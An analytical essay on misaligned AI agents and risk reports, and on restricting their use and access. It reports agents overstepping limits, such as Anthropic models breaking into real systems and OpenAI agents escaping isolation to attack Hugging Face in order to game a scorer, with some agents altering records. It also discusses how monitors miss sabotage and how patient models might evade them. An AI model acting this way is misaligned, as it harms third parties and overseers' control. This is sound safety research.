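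The models attacked real systems to complete the exercise, so the break-ins were not random. But the models were not waiting for an opportunity either, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the assigned task.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. In September it judged them more harshly, concluding that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Correcting the model's information would therefore have been less reliable than closing the internet connection.

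### Form-filling on live websites

The tasks behind Anthropic's next disclosure, on 9 October, looked even less dangerous. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model submitted a tip claiming that the sender remembered someone near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone.

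In another case, Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there to finish its calculations. Other models submitted a real government form or accessed data that the public normally has to pay for. Anthropic described most of this behavior as persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

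None of these jobs would have been on a list of high-stakes tasks. The incidents came from live internet access, which some of the jobs did not need. A form-filling exercise, for example, can use a stored copy of a web page. The police tip did little harm because the department's software marked it as spam, but nothing on Anthropic's side had stopped it.

Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others. The restriction was targeted. Most testing could continue, though with less realism, and the restriction did not cover customers' use of Claude. New blocking tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic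 tested them, but this was to be expected because the tools were designed after the incidents.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

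The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one at the safety organisation Redwood Research. It reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

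The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that mistakes in the benchmark made impossible. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they expected the automated scorer to also check whether they had obtained the answers properly, though OpenAI had apparently never implemented such a check. They therefore tried to find out how the scorer worked, which seems to have been the main reason for the attack.

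The agents' reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But each run had begun as a puzzle about a practice target, and OpenAI had not given any of the agents access to Hugging Face's internal systems. A developer who sorted runs by assigned purpose and intended access could easily have classed them all as low-stakes.

A failure rate per agent would also be misleading. The 700 agents that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of the total, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, but their failures were not independent. One agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents then worked together to reach milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

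Reducing use has an advantage that the earlier formulas left out. Cooperation depends on agents finding one another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Halving the number of agents from 1,000 to 500 cuts the possible pairs from about 500,000 to about 125,000, which could reduce the opportunities for cooperation by three-quarters.

But the number of agents running at the same time on shared infrastructure is what matters, not the number that run in a year. OpenAI could run the same exercises in small, separate batches and lose only some time. Keeping 20,000 agents properly apart would eliminate the pairs of agents altogether, whereas halving their number would leave 10,000, far more than were needed to start the message board.

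The incident also weakens the earlier point that a patient model may not notice a cut in AI use. Agents that can communicate might be able to estimate how many others are running, and might then act on a worse opportunity.

Deployment context greatly affected how often the same behaviour occurred. OpenAI, quoted in CyberScoop, found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions of the public version of ChatGPT. To get the same reduction by running fewer agents, OpenAI would have had to cancel 99% of the runs, even if attacks fell in proportion to runs. The hundredfold drop applies to favourable cases, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the finding is still a reason to estimate *a*, the chance that a model acts on its own aims, separately for each context.

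### Access granted and access obtained

The main objection to targeted restriction is that an agent may be able to obtain access the developer didn't grant. Removing every high-stakes task from the developer's list doesn't help if an agent on a low-stakes task can reach the same systems, which may happen at least once given enough runs.

In the running example, this would add to the risk from ordinary tasks that happen to contain a good opportunity. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts included one serious break-in per 69 million. If ordinary tasks led to break-ins at the same rate, the chance of at least one in a year of 10 million tasks would be about 14%. Halving use would lower it to 7%.

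The 14% is only an illustration. The models in Anthropic's seven runs were told to hack and lacked the safeguards on its public products, so invoice work should lead to break-ins far less often. More capable agents could raise the rate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

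Defenders of targeted restriction can reply that developers can test and repair isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company did this. It paused its cybersecurity evaluations and moved the riskiest internal ones into more strongly isolated environments. It also built software that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside partners to run these evaluations without internet access by default, to verify each time that access is off, and to confirm that each exercise has a solution.

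That last requirement is sensible because many of the cases involved tasks the model could not finish. The OpenAI agents faced impossible exercises, and several of the Claude models could not reach their intended targets. Failed tool calls had a similar effect in ToolPrivBench, leading models to switch to more powerful tools. Screening out impossible tasks would remove one of the main triggers with almost no loss of useful work.

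The break-ins by Anthropic's models strongly support the reply, because the models used a connection that someone had left open and that a check before the exercise would have found. The website incidents do not really raise the objection, because the models already had internet access and the company could take it away. The same is true of a UK AI Security Institute test that eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes. The institute's researchers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions without escaping its test environment. The institute found no resulting harm.

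The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence for the objection. OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability, so checking the settings would not have revealed it. OpenAI could still have repaired the isolation, but it didn't act in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Repairable isolation offers little protection if the developer doesn't act on warnings for weeks.

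After the attack, OpenAI did more than repair its test environments. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, it also quarantined the research model involved and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as a prototype never intended for release, so customers lost no service when it was quarantined. When one model poses most of the danger, withdrawing it can be less disruptive than restricting or reducing the use of all the others.

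Anthropic recommends that partners have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision, and report any success. This test would work less well against a model that waits for its opportunity, because the model might notice a weakness and not report it. Like the secret resources that Axelrod studied, the weakness would be valuable only while the developer didn't know about it. Human testers and models from a different developer should therefore attempt the escape too.

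### Incidents that went unnoticed

These are all cases that somebody eventually detected, often late. The Philadelphia tip was submitted on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The January break-in came to light in August. Anthropic could reach two of the organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

Detection can also fail when a developer has the transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they were misled by the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. In the Hugging Face case, agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* mentions a later finding that OpenAI's agents had communicated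 through more than ten websites not disclosed in earlier accounts.

METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a list can show which circumstances recur, but not how dangerous each one is unless we also know how many runs took place in it. Hacking exercises may be prominent partly because companies searched them first. Anthropic's wider search makes it less likely that the search order fully explains their prominence, at least for break-ins as serious as the four it had already found.

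The incidents are also better evidence about impatient models than patient ones. Most of the agents were trying to finish a task or find out how it would be scored, and they took large risks for a small gain. A patient model with the same skills would have had little reason to join a conspicuous attack for the sake of a benchmark score. If it found a way out of its test environment, it might not use it, and the developer's records would then contain an ordinary failed exercise.

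## How published risk assessments treat usage and opportunity

A developer judging a model with no recorded incidents has to argue from other evidence, such as the model's training, abilities and access. Anthropic has published such arguments since 2025, and METR has reviewed several of them.

### Anthropic's assessments up to April 2026

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as a practice run. They rated the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take misaligned actions leading to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed with that rating but questioned some of the reasoning.

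The pilot covered nine pathways to harm. Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance about pathways that would require a model to work very reliably for a long time without being detected, and less about the others. This judgement is partly about opportunity, because the effort a model needs depends on its access. An agent that can already write to the next model's training data has much less to do than one that must first steal a password to reach it.

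By February 2026, Anthropic was basing its risk assessments on a chain of claims. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 starts with what earlier models and training incentives suggest about the model. It then reports that testing found no dangerous, coherent goals, and argues that the model could not have undermined the tests, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* applies much the same reasoning to eight pathways to sabotage.

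Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) lists usage patterns among its background evidence. Anthropic was using the model heavily for coding, data generation and other agent work, while only certain customers had access. The data generation is more informative than the volume of use, because if any of that data went into training a later model, Mythos Preview had a direct route to one of the catastrophes Anthropic was worried about, however few tasks were involved.

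### The August 2026 formula

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is much more formal. It covers the company's models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known as Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic lists eight pathways through which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

1. Holding back effort across safety research in general.
2. Sabotaging particular pieces of safety research.
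3. Hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. Poisoning the training data of future models.
5. Copying itself to outside computers and operating there independently.
6. Running undetected inside Anthropic's own systems for a long time (a "rogue internal deployment").
7. Undermining research at other large AI developers.
8. Undermining decisions within major governments.

Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. A model that considers sabotage and then writes an innocent answer may therefore have performed a misaligned computation.

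Risk is the total expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after subtracting whatever safeguards prevent. Anthropic first divides it by origin and route:

Total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by accident and acts through one of the eight pathways. Anthropic divides it again into three kinds. Known misalignment is any form that the company has reason to believe exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. For each kind,

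Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

The ratings are in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

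Based on these claims, Anthropic concludes that covered risk is very low, but it rates the risk "low" to allow for uncertainty. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company's previous rating was "very low" and that it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change.

Verbal ratings are hard to multiply. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two "low" probabilities can be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Readers also can't use these ratings to calculate how much the risk would fall if Anthropic ran half as many agents or closed one route to the training data.

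The formula can account for both measures. Neither measure changes its first factor, which resembles *m* in the class-weighted formula. The second factor includes the number and quality of opportunities and the model's ability to exploit them. If Anthropic separated that factor by task and access, it could compare the two measures directly.

Accidents are outside this threat model because Anthropic's definition excludes honest mistakes. Using a model less mainly helps by reducing random failures, so its main benefit would not appear in the result even if Anthropic supplied numbers. The boundary between accidents and misalignment is also unclear. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that an agent that isn't misaligned could carelessly start other agents or train a new model that turned out to be misaligned.

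### When the context is the opportunity itself

The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment matters a great deal for a model that waits for its opportunity. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the triggering context could be the model's confidence that it is outside training and testing, or having enough leverage to gain a lot by acting. He doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind and thinks it might be more dangerous.

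The objection is strongest against the second factor, harm if the misalignment occurs. In the running example, 100 of 10 million tasks are high-stakes. If a misaligned computation occurred on a random task, there would be a 1 in 100,000 chance that the task was high-stakes. If leverage triggers it, every occurrence is on a high-stakes task, so the expected catastrophic harm per occurrence is 100,000 times greater. Multiplying the factors is still correct, provided the estimate of harm is based on situations that would trigger the behaviour. An estimate based on typical use would be far too low.

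Anthropic thinks unknown misalignment is unlikely, mainly because of its experience with earlier models, its experiments training models to misbehave, its knowledge of the training process, and its alignment tests. The models trained to misbehave were not subtle, which suggests that testing would catch a similar model. This is weaker evidence about a model that misbehaves only when it has leverage that the tests did not offer.

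Anthropic accepts that these arguments are weaker for context-dependent misalignment. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. It also lists as a limitation of the report that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic thus comes close to conceding Mowshowitz's objection, although its judgement about capability could still be right.

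### How much depends on repeated attempts

One of the report's central arguments concerns harm that models used inside Anthropic might cause and that people could still reverse. It doesn't cover models generally withholding effort, which Anthropic treats separately. The argument is that a model causing harm would probably try several times, many of the attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, and the company would probably detect at least one and then probably prevent the catastrophe.

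The value of repetition is easy to calculate. If each attempt has an independent chance *d* of detection, the chance of detecting at least one of *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^k

If 60% of attempts occur where the company monitors, and monitoring catches half of those, then *d* is 30%. The table also covers weaker detection.

| Chance of detecting each attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
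|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

If monitoring detects 30% of attempts, a model that tries ten times has a 2.8% chance of escaping notice, while a model that tries once has a 70% chance. The reassurance therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that the model will keep trying. A patient model that waits for one excellent opportunity is the least likely to do that.

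The chance of detecting repeated attempts also depends on whether detections are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitors cannot recognise this type of sabotage at all. For the detection rate for a single attempt to stay at 30%, they must catch 37.5% of attempts when they can recognise it. Ten attempts then give a 79% chance of detection, compared with 97% if detections were independent, and further attempts cannot raise it above 80%.

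Past cases give reason to worry about such blind spots. Anthropic's report discloses that, in one case, unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not notice the break-ins its models committed during hacking exercises until events at OpenAI prompted a large review. Staff found the January break-in only while assembling transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

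A monitor may also see an attempt without recognising it. Mowshowitz doubts that dangerous misalignment would look different from the lesser kinds that companies already detect and tolerate. If an agent often works around restrictions to finish its tasks, people may not investigate one more workaround, even if it serves a different purpose.

Anthropic reasonably replies that a single attempt can involve many detectable steps. To copy itself to outside computers, a model would need to reach its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), move a very large file and find somewhere to run it. If five steps each carried an independent 30% chance of detection, the overall chance would be 83%, even for a model that tried only once. But a model that already had permission to edit training data might need only one step. Removing access therefore takes away some opportunities and makes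 the rest require more steps.

Detection may also come too late. Anthropic expects that irreversible harm from internal use would probably come from a model copying itself out of the company's systems or running undetected inside them. It argues that it would probably stop either before catastrophe. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, especially about a model that had already escaped.

### Could current models hide a strategy?

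The claim supporting most of the others is that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The evidence is that models perform poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving important considerations out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and acting selectively.

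Selective action is the hardest requirement for a model that waits. It must recognise the rare good opportunity without mistaking ordinary tasks for one. If it made that mistake once in a million tasks, it would make about ten clumsy attempts over 10 million tasks a year, all where it had little to gain. If the developer had a 30% chance of detecting each attempt, it should expect about three detections a year and would have about a 95% chance of at least one.

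Ordinary use is valuable here because it gives the developer more chances to catch a careless model. Halving that use would lower the chance of detection to 78%, whereas removing only the high-stakes tasks would barely change it. But if the model made a revealing mistake only once in 100 million tasks, the yearly chance of detection would be just 3%, and the developer would learn little from another year without one.

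Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is probably right about current models but finds some of the evidence weak. The results come from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities could recognise and deliberately perform badly on. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at concealment than it believes, and that many of its other claims would fail if they were. Capabilities could also change suddenly in a larger model, so Anthropic has to make the argument again for each one.

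### Lower volume outside the company

Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from internal use, partly because there is less external use and partly because customers use the models more conservatively, which is a very different reason.

Suppose internal use consists of 10 million tasks with an expected 20 good opportunities, and external use consists of 1 million tasks with an expected two. The model is almost certain to find at least one opportunity inside the company, but it still has an 86% chance of finding one outside, so the tenfold lower volume does not make external use safe. Almost all the reassurance comes from customers limiting what the model is allowed to do. If their more conservative use also made good opportunities 100 times rarer per task, the expected number outside would fall to 0.02 and the chance of finding at least one to 2%.

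That part of the argument needs evidence about particular customers. Two of the eight pathways involve other AI developers and major governments, and one ministry that gave an agent access to important decisions could add more risk than a million people asking for help with their writing. Anthropic is also less confident about preventing harm outside the company. It calls mitigation "somewhat likely" there and "likely" for most internal threats.

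Model 2 shows that usage volume can also understate a model's opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic doesn't plan to release it, so its total use is far lower than it would be after a public launch. But the model still works inside the company, where six of the eight pathways begin. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. There may be good reasons not to release such a model, but a release would mainly have added customers' tasks to the high-stakes work it already does.

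### What METR found

On 20 October, METR published its most relevant review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

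They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples in the internal version, they also thought that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Weaker monitoring affects the argument from repeated attempts because it lowers *d* for every attempt.

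The agreement about the rating is therefore less reassuring than it appears. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if they behave the same in ordinary use. A developer that keeps the same permissions would then face more risk from the same tasks.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to the company's comments. They describe the work as relatively lightweight, and they did not have the wider access to company data that Anthropic later promised independent evaluators.

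METR had such access when it examined a different part of the August report, on the automation of AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Faster automation also increases the number of high-stakes tasks, because agents do more of the work that shapes their successors.

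### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), begins with companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they used internally between 16 February and 16 March. The study concerned rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the developer's authorisation or control.

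METR sorts its evidence into means (what the agents are capable of), motive (whether they would try) and opportunity (what their access and the company's oversight would let them do). These correspond closely to the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This division helps in comparing restrictions because a developer can assess how cutting use or removing access changes opportunity without first determining its models' motives.

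In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release. A good reason to agree is that a model's opportunities can change after release. A company can give an old model a new password, connect its agents to a new database or turn off a monitor at any time. Any of these could create a high-stakes task without changing the model, and an assessment done at release would miss it.

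### Misalignment that spreads during use

Most of these calculations assume that a model's aims are fixed by the time people start using it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* questions that assumption. An agent that acquired an ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to pass it to other agents, who could then help achieve it. It could spread the goal through shared context, such as notes and messages that other agents read, or, more speculatively, through stored memories or training updates made while the model is in service.

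The essay describes this as the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently adversarial, though still quite unlikely because these systems are so unreliable. If it happened, *m* would no longer be the same for all copies. A developer could test a fresh copy and find nothing wrong even though another copy had picked up a harmful goal from its working notes.

How far the goal spreads can depend sharply on how many agents share information. If each affected agent passed the goal to an average of 1.6 others, a chain starting with one agent would add about 110 newly affected agents in the tenth round. If the developer halved the number of agents reading each set of notes, the average would fall to 0.8, and chains would end after reaching an average of about five agents in total.

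Using fewer agents might achieve this, but only if fewer of them read the same notes. A developer could get the same result by giving each team separate notes, or a better one by deleting the notes at the end of each job. A risk report should therefore count shared memories and message channels as affordances, and include tests of agents that have been working for weeks.

### Adapting a method designed for misuse

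Methods for assessing the risk from people who misuse AI are already more numerical. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a December 2025 companion to the cyberattack study with nine risk models, describes a six-step process. Analysts define a scenario, divide it into measurable quantities, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, estimate how the AI changes each quantity, and combine the results into an overall risk estimate.

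In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each attack 20 hospitals a year. If 5% of attacks succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected annual loss without AI is $100 million. If experts judge from a model's scores on hacking tests that it would raise the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $160 million, so the model adds $60 million. A full analysis would use ranges instead of single values.

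Several parts of this must change for a misaligned model. Copies of one model don't make partly separate decisions the way one hundred criminal groups do, so *m* has to stay outside the sum. The estimate without AI is also mostly unnecessary, because sabotage by the model cannot happen without the model, whereas hospitals face criminals either way.

Benchmark scores are also less useful. They can show whether a model has the skill for an attack, but not whether it would attack or would have the opportunity in its job. A model may also do badly on a benchmark deliberately, which isn't a problem when the attacker is a criminal and the benchmark tests only the tool the criminal uses. Analysts would need to add access logs, tests of the restrictions, and experiments that measure how the probability of the model acting changes with the quality of the opportunity.

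The number of attempts cannot be a fixed input, so the analyst has to revise the estimates for the remaining tasks after every restriction.

### A template for one pathway

An imaginary AI developer assessing pathway 4, the poisoning of a future model's training data, would first list every context from which an agent could change that data, including through permissions the agent's job does not require. It would then count the tasks in each context over a year and rate opportunity quality by whether the agent could make a lasting change, whether anyone would check that change before training, and how much the model could gain.

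The chance that a misaligned model would act is very uncertain, so each context gets a range:

| Context | Tasks per year | Opportunity quality | Chance of acting per task | Good opportunities expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Agent writes training data and approves it | 50 | High | 2% to 20% | 1 to 10 |
| B. Agent filters data and people check samples | 2,000 | Medium | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.2 to 2 |
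| C. Coding agent has unneeded write access to the data | 100,000 | Low | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| D. Office work with no known access | 10 million | Very low | 0 to 1 in 100 million | 0 to 0.1 |

If the model is misaligned, the developer should expect between 1.3 and 13.1 good opportunities a year in total. About three-quarters of these come from the 50 tasks in Context A. Context D contains 99% of the tasks but contributes at most 0.1 of an opportunity.

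Let G be the expected number of good opportunities and q the chance that an attempt causes catastrophic harm before anyone prevents it. If only the first attempt matters, the yearly risk from this pathway is

m × (1 − e^(−G)) × q

Suppose *m* is between 0.1% and 5% and *q* is between 10% and 63%. The upper value of *q* is an assumed 90% chance that an attempt succeeds multiplied by an assumed 70% chance that it escapes detection. It covers a single attempt, since the model may make only one.

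| Measure | Good opportunities left | Chance of at least one | Yearly catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 to 13.1 | 73% to over 99.9% | 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 32 |
| Halve all use | 0.65 to 6.55 | 48% to 99.9% | 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 32 |
| Close A | 0.3 to 3.1 | 26% to 95% | 1 in 39,000 to 1 in 33 |
| Close A and B | 0.1 to 1.1 | 10% to 67% | 1 in 105,000 to 1 in 48 |
| Close A, B and C | 0 to 0.1 | 0% to 10% | 0 to 1 in 330 |

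The ranges are very wide because the evidence for *m*, *a* and *q* is poor, but they still help with the decision. At the pessimistic end, halving all use barely reduces the risk, and closing only the most obvious context reduces it slightly more. Closing A, B and C reduces it by about 90% while removing about 1% of the tasks.

The developer should claim that reduction only for contexts it has shown to be closed. If it has only told coding agents not to use their write access, or changed a setting without testing it, context C still counts in full. If tests show that the change blocked access in 90% of those tasks, C still contributes 0.01 to 0.1 good opportunities. With D included, the chance of at least one good opportunity would then be between 1% and 18%.

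The developer also has to reassess the remaining contexts. Suppose it closes A and B, and the model responds by becoming ten times as willing to act in context C. The upper estimate for C would rise from one good opportunity to ten, and the chance of at least one would return to almost 100%. The table's figure of 67% after closing A and B is therefore too low if the model knows that its better opportunities are gone.

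## What each restriction costs, and the rules in force or proposed

Closing contexts A, B and C in the training-data example removes about 1% of the tasks but could remove far more than 1% of the value. In the running example, removing all 100 high-stakes tasks would lose as much value as halving all use if each high-stakes task were worth about 100,000 ordinary ones. This is possible, because an agent that fixes a fault in a large training run may save its company millions of dollars, while correcting the date on an invoice is worth perhaps a few cents.

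The cost also depends on who else could do the work. If an engineer can release the cloud company's update for $200, barring the agent from production costs the company about $200 per update, even if the update is worth far more. If the task is stopping a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds, no engineer can take over, and the company loses the task's full value. A targeted restriction costs little when the high-stakes tasks are few and people or safer software can do them instead.

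Some restrictions barely affect an agent's work, because agents often hold permissions that none of their tasks require. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Deciding whether to remove a permission is harder when it makes the agent more useful.

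### A firm whose AI gains authority as it improves

Choi models a firm that faces this trade-off. The firm chooses α, how widely to deploy AI across the organisation, and d, how much to spend on security. Three other quantities are fixed: the AI's capability (θ), the organisation's readiness to use it well (μ), and the severity of the loss if someone breaches the system (λ). The firm's profit is

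π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the benefit of using AI, and α²/2 is the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The loss from a breach is λαθ. This loss depends on capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to data and more authority to act.

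For any given α, the firm should increase d until one more unit of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one unit:

λθα² / (α + d)² = 1

This gives d = α(√(λθ) − 1), which is positive only if λθ exceeds 1. The chance of a breach is then 1/√(λθ) and the expected loss is α√(λθ). Adding the security spending brings the total cost of security to α(2√(λθ) − 1), so profit becomes

π = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

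Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the best scope, provided the result is positive:

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

Suppose λ is 9 and μ is 10. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Situation | Best scope | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | 6 | 12 | 33% | 18 |
| Capability 4, authority rises with it | 3 | 15 | 17% | 4.5 |
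| Capability 4, authority stays at its old level | 9 | 18 | 33% | 40.5 |

If authority rises with capability, upgrading to the more capable AI halves the best scope and cuts profit by three-quarters, so the firm would do better to keep the old system. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap". On these numbers, a new system would need a capability above 25 to avoid it. If the firm upgrades but keeps the AI's authority at its old level, the best scope rises to 9 and profit more than doubles.

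That last result assumes that the new system is just as productive without the extra authority, which is doubtful, since Choi's premise is that many high-value uses require it. But restricting access can let a firm use AI more even if it loses some or all of the gain. If the firm got only half of the improvement in capability under the old level of authority, the best scope would still be 7.5. If it got none, the best scope would be 6, twice what the firm would choose with the wider authority.

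Choi's model covers security breaches rather than misaligned AI. Its treatment of loss applies reasonably well to both, because a hacker and a misaligned AI can do similar damage with access to every patient record. Its breach probability doesn't apply to misaligned AI, because security spending keeps intruders out, while a misaligned agent may already have valid permission to take the harmful action. Choi's model also treats damage as proportional to scope, but one badly chosen permission could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

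Choi has no data on how much authority firms give AI systems of different capability, and says no existing dataset records it. Choi's model shows what follows if authority and capability rise together, but not how often they do.

An extension that counts harm to people outside the firm is especially relevant to catastrophic risk, because much of the harm would fall on them. If a breach does half as much harm to outsiders as to the firm, a regulator who could limit deployment but not control the firm's security spending would subtract 2.5√(λθ) instead of 2√(λθ). At capability 4 with the wider authority, the regulator's best scope is zero, although the firm would choose 3. With the old level of authority, the regulator's best scope is 7.5.

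### Choosing which access to remove

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, which supplied the terms "affordance" and "permission", also sets out a procedure for restricting them, starting with the deployment context. Stix and colleagues suggest treating a context as high-stakes if a malfunction there could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm, and complexity and a lack of time to respond make the failure likely to spread. Their initial list is critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. The cloud company's agent probably qualifies, because hospitals and banks depend on its production systems.

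The company would then trace how a failure could spread to other systems, including ones that contain no AI. Stix and colleagues recommend this for ordinary contexts too, since a system that looks harmless alone may feed its output into one that can cause harm.

Next, the company would check whether the job requires each of the agent's affordances. For each one it keeps, it would list every action the affordance makes possible, including unintended ones. An agent that can create cloud accounts, for example, could give itself more computing power or wider privileges. The company would then limit each affordance by granting only the permissions the task requires, weighing the benefit of each permission against the oversight it removes. For instance, an agent with permission to run any code can do so without its user noticing.

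Stix and colleagues warn that, at both stages, a future AI system might persuade a poorly informed user to grant it more permissions. The cloud company could guard against this by requiring someone who does not work with the agent to approve any new permission. It would repeat the whole review at set intervals and whenever the risk changed.

The procedure is practical because nobody has to know whether the model is misaligned. But it gives no rule for deciding when a useful permission is too dangerous, and most of the loss from restricting access depends on that decision. Stix and colleagues also expect the approach to become harder to maintain, because commercial and military competition will push organisations to give AI more access and more capable systems may find ways around the limits. Some agents have already got around limits by obtaining access nobody had granted them.

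*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes using test results to decide which permissions an AI system should have. A defence or intelligence agency first tests the system on questions that resemble its intended job. From the wrong answers, the agency works backwards to the affordances and permissions that would let the system cause harm by acting on those answers. It then removes those that a wrong action requires but the correct one does not.

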